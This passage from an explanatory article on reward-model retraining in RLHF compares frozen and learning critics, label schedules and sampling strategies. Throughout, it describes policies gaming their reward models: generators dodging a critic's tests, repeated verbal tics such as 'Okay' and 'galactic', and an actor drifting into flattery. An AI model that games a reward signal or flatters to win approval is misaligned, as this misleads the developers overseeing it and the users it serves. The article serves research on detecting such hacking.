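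Wu and colleagues also froze the critic while keeping the validator. In programming, the share of the frozen critic's test cases that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, because the generator learned to avoid the kinds of error the critic tested for. With a critic that kept learning, the share stayed above 39%. The effect on the generator was small. After training with the frozen critic, it solved one more of HumanEval's 164 problems than before, and after training with the learning critic, it solved three more.

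The biography results show the drawback of freezing the critic more clearly, though not in the main score, precision. With a 4-billion-parameter generator, precision was slightly higher with the frozen critic (0.825) than with the learning critic (0.817), but the generator reached it by writing less. With the frozen critic, it gave 17.8 correct facts per biography, down from 19.6 before training. With the learning critic, it gave 21.6.

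When the researchers replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, precision fell to 0.607, below the untrained model's 0.619, even though the critic kept learning. The method therefore depends on accurate verdicts from outside the two models. Where a validator can supply them, a learned critic can direct it to the weakest points in an answer. Essays and advice usually have no such validator, although developers most need reward models for these tasks.

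### What fresh labels can miss

Collecting new labels does not help if the labelers miss the same errors as the reward model. Wang and colleagues warn that a judge and a policy that adapt to each other can settle on a new form of reward hacking that is harder to detect. Most of the experiments above cannot test for this, because they use a program or a larger model as the labeler and measure success by that labeler's standard. They show what retraining can do when the labels are right on average.

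Comparing replies two at a time can miss faults even when every judgment is reasonable. In the counseling experiment, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. In a similar experiment on creative writing, almost every story came to contain the word "galactic". A person who compares two replies has no reason to object to either habit, because each is a fault only when it recurs across many answers. Letting the reward model see up to four turns of the same conversation didn't prevent hacking. Someone has to read many of the actor's answers together to find such patterns.

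Retraining can also bring back the cycles that a frozen reward model prevents. In the earlier example, we refitted the warmth model after every greedy policy change, and the actor alternated between ordinary answers and flattery. Pooling the labels from all rounds would end that cycle. After one round of flattery, the pooled fit would keep $w$ near −1.67, because the many flattering answers would outweigh the few warm ones in later rounds. The actor would then give ordinary answers and earn a true reward of about 0. It still would not learn to give the good answer, because no value of $w$ ranks that answer first. Gauthier and colleagues found that retraining was most likely to fail when the reward model was too small to represent the true reward, and that a larger one helped.

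### When to collect labels, and on which answers

None of the main experiments in these studies varies the time between labeling rounds while keeping the total number of labels fixed, so they don't establish a best schedule. The studies give better evidence about which answers to label. Wolf and colleagues' results favour keeping the old labels and adding new ones on the latest policy's answers, and PBRR's favour comparing the current policy with a reference policy. The old labels also matter because, if the policy restarts from the beginning, the judge must be reliable on early behaviour too.

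In the three-answer example, a random sample of 300 answers from the reference policy will probably miss the flattering answer. At a tilt of 0.85, where the true reward peaks, a sample of the same size misses it only about 4% of the time. At a tilt of 2, the sample would almost certainly include it, but the true reward would already be below zero. The best time to label is therefore after the actor has moved far enough for exploits to appear in a sample, but before they lower the true reward much. In practice, developers don't know when that is, so several small rounds of labeling are safer than one large round at the end.

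Choosing which answers to label by their learned score can reveal some exploits even earlier. Among 10,000 answers from the reference policy, about ten would be flattering, and those ten would have the highest scores. Labeling the ten top-scoring answers would almost certainly expose the error before training began. These labels should supplement random ones, because a reward model trained only on high-scoring answers would have little information about the rest. If the reference policy flattered only once in a billion answers, the sample would probably contain no flattering answers, and only labels on the trained actor's answers could reveal the error.
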